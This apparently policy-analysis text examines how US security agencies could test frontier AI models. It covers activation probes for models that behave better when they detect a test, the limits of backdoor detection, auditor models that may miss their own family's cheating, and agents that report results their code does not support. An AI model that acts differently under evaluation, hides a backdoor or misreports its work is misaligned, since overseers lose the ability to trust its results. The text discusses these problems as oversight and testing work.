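As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running the weights can record. Testers who suspect that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test can record its activations for a thousand prompts that are obviously tests and a thousand from ordinary use, then fit a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about whether the model is being tested. The testers can then weaken the pattern the probe found while the model attempts a hacking task and see whether its score changes.

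The operators in LawAI's power-grid scenario would need this skill. Probing has serious limits, though. A probe finds only what the testers thought to look for, and it may pick up something incidental, such as the tidier wording of test prompts, so a clean result doesn't prove that there is no backdoor.

### Training models from scratch

Researchers who train their own small models can plant a backdoor in one of two otherwise identical models and see whether their detection method picks the right one. They can't check the method this way on somebody else's model, because they don't know in advance whether it has a backdoor.

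Such experiments are cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with one billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would finish in about 83 hours, and renting it would cost around $200.

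A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for the largest models, would take the same chip about 69 million hours. Thirty thousand chips would need more than three months. These estimates exclude failed runs and the experiments that come before the final one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the global total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which is enough for many such runs.

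### The case for hands-on training experience

Outsiders often guess wrong about how frontier models are made. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote for Anthropic that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Overestimating is easy because the rule of thumb multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training text, so an analyst who guesses both at twice their true values gets four times the true figure.

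A security agency could make the same mistake about China. If its analysts assume that a strong model requires a huge number of chips, they may dismiss a developer with few chips but good methods. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish raised a similar concern about regulation, warning that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The report says he added that Anthropic now recommends a threshold one-tenth as high.

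People who have trained models are also more likely to know where improvements come from. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so an analyst who looked only at the first stage would have missed them.

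However, Kaplan's disclosure is weaker evidence for hiring model-builders than it first appears. Outsiders guessed wrong largely because Anthropic didn't share the numbers, and experienced people were among those guessing. The statement also covers most, but not all, of the year's models. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. An agency employee who had trained models might have given a wider range of estimates, but probably couldn't have worked out the true figure.

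### The case against

Methods change within months, as the two GLM models show, so a researcher who left a frontier company in 2024 has missed a great deal. The basics last longer, and someone who has watched a training run go wrong will still recognize many of the symptoms two years later.

The newest methods are also secret. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An agency that practices with published methods will learn some that the leading companies have already replaced.

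METR's staff did see the evidence, though, because Anthropic gave them access. Such access is more useful for learning about new methods than a government training program, but using it well still requires research experience. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

There is a fairly strong case for an agency to have a few people who can fine-tune models, probe them and train small ones. These skills cost little to practice, and they let the agency answer questions it can't answer by prompting. The case for training a frontier model just to become better at testing is weak, because it would require hundreds of researchers whom the companies also want and still wouldn't reveal how those companies build their models.

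### What the US government builds itself

The Energy Department's laboratories come closest to a government model-building program. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models". The law also refers to "self-improving" models, which are trained on the laboratories' discoveries and then help design the next experiments.

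The laboratories' main advantage is data. They hold decades of scientific records, and supercomputers such as Venado and El Capitan can simulate nuclear reactions, aging materials and the effects of weapons in detail available almost nowhere else. A model trained on the results could be very good at physics without being a frontier model in the usual sense. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado for general reasoning.

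The budget is also small by frontier standards. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 60 million H100 hours. That is slightly less than a single training run of 10²⁶ operations needs, and it would leave nothing for staff or earlier experiments. The money would have gone further with the models of early 2025. In a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars.

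The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's flagship program for using AI in science. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that also covers the reserve corps, tells the department to use the program to apply AI to national security, including through partnerships with companies. It also asks for a plan, due within 90 days, to give security agencies enough computing power. The plan is supposed to include high-security computing centers and a test range for AI, if Congress funds them.

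The memorandum's general policy is to adapt commercial or open-source models. Where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations", agencies may use customized models or "develop AI technologies internally". This permission comes with no target or budget, and it covers anything from a small program that sorts satellite images to a full language model. Neither the memorandum nor the budget law calls for a general-purpose government model to compete with Claude or GPT.

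### AI agents as a substitute for staff

An agency that can't hire enough researchers might let AI agents do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for running models.

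An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of the work, because somebody has to find out which tasks failed. Suppose each task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. A hundred tasks would require 50 hours of checking and 162 hours to redo the 54 failures. The total is 212 hours instead of 300, a saving of about 29%. If checking takes more than 46% of the time needed to do the task, the agency loses time. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing useful, neither of which is quite true.

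The agents will probably improve soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Choosing experiments is a more senior skill, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts at it. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The eight open-ended tasks included training small language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Each person or model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100 GPU.

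Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, most of which was salary. For small training experiments, one experienced researcher at an agency could plausibly direct work that used to occupy several.

The models' main weakness was in judging whether a result meant anything, which the experts did better and a testing agency needs to do well. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the models' submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new method, but neither did the experts', so this is of little help in deciding who should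 do the work.

The tasks also had a clear score to aim for, which security questions often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop reliably. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research agents, cites earlier work in which agents often failed to finish experiments or reported results that didn't match their code.

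Computing power also limits the savings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labor with the same chips then gives only about 3.5 times the progress, because the extra researchers, human or AI, have to wait for chips. The exponents are a guess about AI companies and may not fit a testing team, but an agency with a hundred agents and eight chips would still be short of computing power.

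### Judging a company with its own model

The best agents run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an agency that relied on them would be using a company's product to judge that company's other products. The agent might miss flaws that its own model shares with the one being tested, or judge a related model too leniently. The company could also change or withdraw the agent. The memorandum addresses part of this problem by directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system their missions depend on.

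TasteVal shows how easily the arrangement arises. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every model's runs, including Opus 5.5's own, and it flagged none of that model's official submissions. The result may well be right, but the researchers' check wouldn't show whether it is. They confirmed each flagged submission by hand, which guards against false accusations but doesn't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, and an agency that tests models on weapons or hacking should expect more refusals.

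Auditing with a rival company's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. An open-weight model on the agency's own servers can't be withdrawn, and using it reveals nothing to the company being tested, but it will usually be several months behind the leading models.

The agency can also measure how often its auditor misses cheating. If staff plant cheating in 50 runs and the auditor catches all 50, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than 6% of cheating of that kind. The planted examples have to resemble what a strong model might do, so the people who invent them should have run such experiments themselves.

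## Relying on the AI companies

An agency with few AI researchers of its own can ask the people who built the model for help. The American government did so throughout 2026 and had problems with contracts, access and verifying what the companies told it.

### What the companies have

The companies own the models, employ the people who made them and learn about new abilities first, because they test models that nobody outside can use yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The reduced version scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one.

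Neither attack threatened a system in use, but code-breaking is the NSA's specialty, and a company had advanced it with a general-purpose model. The NSA had the same model by April and may have noticed the same ability. If the model had been an unreleased successor, the NSA would have had to wait for the company to disclose the ability or give it access.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz separately assess NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI and national security. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a major customer of a technology it can't replicate or easily give up. On this view, the memorandum is meant to manage that dependence.

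### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute began over two limits in Anthropic's contract, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. In February 2026, the department moved to cut the company off and make its vendors do the same. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

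The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, went on using Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos. Two sources confirmed this to Axios in April, and one said other parts of the department were using it too (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials had also pressed for more agencies to get Mythos so they could search their own networks for flaws.

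The dispute was about who decides what the government may do with a model, so more AI researchers at the Pentagon would not have settled it. They could have helped estimate how much the department would lose by switching suppliers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. To answer that for a particular agency, someone has to run the rival models on the agency's own tasks. The NSA's behavior suggests that people there expected a real loss, although the agency has not publicly explained its choice.

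### The loss of Mythos 5

On a Friday in mid-June, Trump administration officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its new Mythos and Fable models or face federal licensing restrictions, according to a source who spoke to Axios (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, 2026). The officials cited a national security threat but gave no details, although Anthropic had completed pre-release testing with the government.

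The restrictions also meant that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, which analysts had reportedly been using to attack their own networks in search of weak points.

*U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, from the less established outlet defence-industry.eu, links the two events, reporting that the restrictions followed controlled tests in which Mythos 5 broke into NSA systems. Citing unofficial sources, it adds that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model for a time, and that the company refused. This account is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials gave no details, and both versions rest on anonymous sources. If the tests did prompt the order, the NSA found holes in its networks and then lost the model it would have wanted to use to check the repairs.

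The government, not Anthropic, cut off the NSA's access to Mythos 5 in June, so the episode is poor evidence that companies are unreliable suppliers. It is better evidence that skilled staff and access to a model are separate needs. A hundred excellent researchers at the NSA would still have lost the model if they reached it through Anthropic's servers, though they could have switched to an open-weight model or a rival's. A copy of the weights in a government facility might have kept running, depending on what the government's order covered.

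Technical staff might have made more difference before the phone call. They could have helped judge whether the danger justified a 90-minute deadline and told Anthropic what to fix.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The companies began warning about encryption privately, months before the public heard of the warnings. VandeHei dates these conversations to the summer and reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

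On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes their joint statement as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. The two messages are compatible because a spy can copy encrypted data today and unlock it years later. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

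Some coverage made stronger claims than the agencies had. Tangermann (2026) ran under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but the NSA had reported only discoveries that "impact the security" of some systems in its notice.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect the current American post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public. Alspach (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* that the companies did not identify the algorithms or the models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

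Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had already told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who made it. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC also kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030.

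Whitehouse's comments to journalists do not make clear whether "valid" meant that British mathematicians had checked the work themselves or that they trusted the NSA's check. Both countries' signals agencies have long employed mathematicians to make and break codes, so they are better prepared to check this kind of finding than almost any other that an AI company might bring them.

The difficulty of the check depends on the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the July attack on HAWK is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The attack on AES is harder to confirm, because it only speeds up a calculation that would still take too long to run. A computer can check a formal proof of the speedup, but a human expert still has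 to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

The December announcements combined several claims, and checking each one takes different knowledge.

| Claim | Who made it | What an agency needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Anthropic and OpenAI, with confirmation from the NCSC | Cryptographers and the companies' full methods |
| The public faces no immediate threat | Both companies, US agencies and the NCSC | Knowledge of which systems use the algorithms, and an estimate of what an attack would cost |
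| More computing power could plausibly crack encryption | The companies, according to VandeHei | Access to the unreleased models, and experience of how results improve with computing power |
| Slowing research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries | The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, according to Alspach | Intelligence on foreign laboratories, and tests of their models |

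The NSA has deep expertise for judging the first two claims. The third matters most for deciding how urgently to act, but it is a forecast about an AI system, and even a brilliant cryptographer who has never run a frontier model would have little basis for judging it.

### The reported pause

The administration's first response was reportedly to ask the companies to stop. Two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News reprint, 2026). Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

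The sources said the NSA was considering further rules that would require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make it harder for commercial users to use AI to look for weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On December 8, the NSA responded in a statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as a defense against foreign spies targeting the companies' models, research and people. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters story, presented the statement as a response to the reports of a pause and new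 restrictions. But the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause. An agency could ask companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology in general, so the statement does not refute the central report.

Whether a pause was wise depends largely on how far behind foreign developers are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also held for cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But they describe models' general ability, and a source close to a company would have reason to emphasize the delay. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans couldn't.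 Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal the American work, which would make continuing the research risky too. The NSA can assess the danger of theft better than the companies can, but judging how quickly a Chinese model could repeat the discoveries depends partly on AI expertise.

### The companies' reasons to warn

The companies' conduct in the encryption episode looks fairly good. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that the government was right to make the decisions about research into code-breaking.

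Companies had come forward before. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. In August, both companies joined more than 100 others in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

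AI companies also have a self-interest in warning the government about dangerous abilities. A company that hid one would probably be blamed once a rival or a criminal revealed it. An early warning also gives the company some influence over what the government does next. The companies also need the same protection as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

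However, the company decides when to give a voluntary warning and what to include. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they gave warning. The NSA's reported interest in a mandatory first look suggests that some officials don't want to depend on the companies' goodwill. Officials can also damage that goodwill. A company that finishes testing with the government and then gets 90 minutes to withdraw its product has less reason to volunteer a warning next time.

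### The buyer's problem

Even an honest AI company has a commercial interest in how it describes its models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That month, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. In the same announcement, OpenAI was warning officials about a risk and telling customers that its product was very powerful.

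An agency that can't check a seller's claims can't tell good advice from bad. Anthropic said in June that Mythos had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software in about two months. An agency deciding how much to spend on the model would want to know how many of these an attacker could exploit, how many a cheaper model would have found and how many affect software that the agency runs. Without people who can examine a sample, it would have to rely on the company's count.

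An agency that can't test AI models itself can't tell how much a company's approval lowers the risk of a serious flaw. Suppose that one in five models has such a flaw. If the company approves every model, an approved model still has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the company catches half of the flawed models and withholds approval only from those, the chance falls to about 11%.

Now suppose the agency runs its own test, which catches 80% of the flawed models that reach it and never rejects a sound one. The chance that a model passing both checks is flawed falls to about 2% with the careful company and 5% with the careless one. The company's honesty still matters, but much less. These figures assume the agency's test catches flaws the company missed as often as it catches any others. If the agency and the company use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the benefit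 will be smaller.

### Using several suppliers

NSPM-11 is meant to reduce dependence on any one company. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

Using more than one supplier works best when their models are close in ability. In May, Axios described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos, though the later version of Mythos Preview did better in the British tests. An agency with both models could have lost access to either one and kept much of the ability. A second supplier can also corroborate the first one's findings. The encryption findings are harder to dismiss because two competing companies separately found weaknesses, although the companies did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones.

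A second supplier helps less when the government itself restricts access. Soon after the June order against Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials could exempt the agencies from such limits, but they apparently did not exempt all of the NSA from the limits on Mythos 5.

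Having several suppliers also creates more work for testers, who have to compare the models on tasks that resemble the agency's own. If the agency leaves the comparison to one of the competitors, it is again relying on a company with a stake in the result. Rivals also share some interests, such as persuading the government to buy more AI, and a second company's opinion adds little on those questions.

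### Bringing in company staff with clearances

Another remedy is to get security clearances for some of a company's employees and have them work inside the agency. Nobody at the company's headquarters may look at a classified task, but a cleared engineer who helped to train the model can see why it is failing on one.

The pool of such people is limited because many of the companies' researchers are not US citizens. The proposed cryptography rules would face the same problem. According to Reuters, the companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or keep them out of key research, and some non-American cryptographers feared losing access to their own work if the government classified it.

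A security clearance means the government trusts someone to keep secrets, but it doesn't make them a neutral judge of their employer's product. An Anthropic engineer embedded in an agency can explain how to get better results from Claude, but is badly placed to advise the agency to switch to GPT. The company can also recall the engineer, perhaps during a contract dispute, when the agency would need the help most. The agency could avoid this by hiring the engineer outright, but that brings other conflicts of interest, which are part of the wider problem of capture.

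The arrangement is therefore most useful for running a model that the agency has already chosen, and it works better if at least one agency employee understands the work well enough to question it. That employee needs to be able to ask for a test that could prove the engineer wrong and understand the result, but doesn't have to know the model as well as the engineer does.

### Enforcing the contract

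The strictest remedy is a contract term. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule is about what a company is able to do, so a promise not to switch a model off would not satisfy it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always stop the service, replace the model with another version or tighten its filters. Read literally, the rule requires the government to have its own working copy of any model a mission depends on, in a facility the company doesn't control.

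Anyone would notice if the company broke the rule by turning the system off. An ordinary engineer can also easily detect a change to a stored copy by computing a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, because changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint. But the fingerprint can't show whether the company trained unwanted behavior into the model before delivery.

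Changes to a model on the company's servers are harder to detect. The agency could regularly give the model a varied set of tasks and watch for a drop in the score. Suppose the model normally solves 60% of them. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency would need to compare results from about 400 tasks before the change with about 400 after it. Noticing a fall to 58% with the same error rates would take about 9,500 tasks each time. A narrow change, such as a new refusal to discuss one type of weapon, might not affect the overall score at all, and testers would find it only if their tasks included that subject.

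Agencies need the same knowledge to enforce the penalties. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. One shutdown at a critical moment might not count as a pattern. To prove that a company made secret changes, an agency would need records of its own tests that it could defend against the company's experts in court.

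An agency head can also waive the penalty for up to a year if national security requires the relationship, but must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The exception is sensible, but it weakens the threat, because a company can expect a waiver if an agency has no good substitute for its model. The NSA kept using Mythos during the Pentagon's ban, which shows how reluctant an agency can be to give up a better model.

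Nguyen argues that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it" and wants the government to have its own evaluation methods, test range, computing power and talent. The memorandum provides for some of this by giving the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. With these, each agency wouldn't have to invent its own methods, but someone would still have to adapt them to new models and interpret strange results.

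An agency without experts could therefore enforce the clearest part of the rule but would mostly have to trust the company on the rest. It would also struggle to judge requests for permission to replace a model. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model might want to replace it the same day, during a military operation that relies on it. A contracting officer can sign the approval, but someone has to first run both versions to find out what else has changed.

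## Relying on a civilian AI institute

An agency that can't hire enough researchers and doesn't want to take a company's word about its models can turn to a civilian institute. The institute employs specialists, signs agreements with the companies, tests their models and passes the results to the agencies that need them.

The main argument for this arrangement is that very few people can do the work. If ten agencies each built a team of five, they would need fifty people with the same rare skills. A shared team of twenty could serve all ten, as long as they don't all need it at once. AI companies would deal with one government tester. Most of the staff wouldn't need security clearances, because most of the work doesn't involve secrets.

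The disadvantage is that agencies have to wait their turn. If an institute has 12 testers and each evaluation takes four of them three weeks, it can test three models at a time. A fourth model finished in the same week as the first three would have to wait about three weeks. Even if the company gives the government the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, only about nine would remain for a test that takes 21. An agency that shares a testing team therefore needs to agree in advance whose work goes first, and it would help to have a few people of its own who can run a rough test in the meantime.

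### The TRAINS task force

CAISI works with the security agencies mainly through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI's predecessor founded the group in November 2024 and chaired it. The first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's chief AI office, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

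The members develop tests and assess risks together, and they run red-team exercises. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, and conventional military uses. In a biology test, for example, CAISI's engineers can get the model to make a proper attempt at planning an experiment, and a biologist from another agency can judge whether the plan would work.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that CAISI's agreements with companies support testing in classified settings. An NSA specialist could therefore help test an unreleased model even if the NSA had no agreement with its developer.

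TRAINS depends on the expertise, equipment and money its members contribute, so an agency needs a representative with technical expertise. Someone who has never run an evaluation can describe the agency's worries, but probably won't notice that a test's token cap is too low or that its mock network looks nothing like the agency's own. The task force lets each agency employ fewer AI specialists, but each still needs at least one or two.

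### The British and American institutes compared

The British institute is much better funded than CAISI, the American center. In July 2026, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much, which would be a little under $90 million. In November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for Britain. The two estimates of British funding are close, and the ratios differ mainly because only Transformer counted the loan.

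| | CAISI | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million borrowed for 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Slightly over 20 in late 2025, with departures since | More than three times as many |
| Legal power over AI companies | None | None |
| Main published tests since June 2026 | Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the documents for GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

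The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, so it can spend up to twice as much per employee. The extra money could matter a great deal for computing power, since a single attempt at one of its mock attacks can use 100 million tokens.

Pay also makes it hard for CAISI to hire. According to FAS, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for the vast majority of government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. CAISI has to hire under that cap, so a bigger budget alone would not let it match the companies' offers.

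CAISI doesn't seem to have had worse access to models. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. When CAISI and UK AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July, they compared it with American models whose outer layer of safeguards had been switched off, according to their joint assessment.

The British institute's record looks better than CAISI's partly because more of it is public. Companies decide which outside findings to credit in their documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately or through classified channels. An official with a clearance might therefore see a smaller gap between the two institutes than the public does.

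The British institute also has better connections. It has links with GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that the institute feeds its work into regulation and appears to have more influence across government than CAISI, although neither has direct regulatory powers. These connections depend partly on who holds the jobs, so they could weaken quickly if a few people left.

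Even Britain does not rely solely on its civilian AI institute. The NSA sent the companies' encryption findings to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute may have helped privately, but GCHQ has its own experts to check the mathematics of code-breaking.

### CAISI's difficult year

In April 2026, officials chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out after four days, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

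If the Post's account is right, CAISI, a civilian testing center, lost its director because of a quarrel over a Pentagon contract. Agencies that relied on CAISI would have had no say in the matter. The episode may also have discouraged other candidates, because most people with recent experience of frontier models got it at one of a few companies, any of which could be next to fall out with the White House.

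In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements show that a civilian body without legal powers can persuade competing companies to hand over unreleased models. But the Commerce Department had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit its secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. An agency that gets access through CAISI depends on terms that another department sets and can change. Later in May, Commerce removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

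Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new executive order. The center was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

Some publication continued after the order, although the Associated Press later stated that the center had "stopped publishing its research". NIST published CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. The center's NIST page also lists work on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and two newer guidance documents, but no new report devoted to an American model. The pause therefore seems to have applied mainly to American companies' products, for which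 outside scrutiny would have been most useful to an agency buying them.

A security agency could still get CAISI's unpublished results, so the pause harmed the NSA less than it harmed a hospital or a university. But the pause made it harder for outside researchers to catch CAISI's mistakes, such as setting a token cap too low.

Later in June, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes CAISI's role as peripheral. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in early discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

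The model's abilities were also only part of the dispute. According to the White House's account in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. No hacking test could have shown whether that organization should have had the model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about banks helped persuade White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to reopen talks with Anthropic.

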